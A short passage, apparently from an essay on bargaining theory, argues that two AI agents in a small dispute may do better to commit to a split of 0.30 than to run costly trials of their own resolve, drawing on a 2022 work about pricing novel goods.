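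The agents may sometimes do better not to find out how strong their own resolve is. In *Pricing Novel Goods* (2022), a seller is unsure how much she would mind parting with something. She can pay to find out and make the sale depend on the answer, or commit to the sale without knowing. If finding out costs too much, she never does so, and any sale she agrees to is unconditional. Realistic trials of an AI agent's resolve would have to be long, and the agent would have to believe that its losses were real, so the trials could use up much of what is at stake in a small dispute. A and B would then probably do better to settle on 0.30 and promise not to reopen the terms, if they can make that promise binding.
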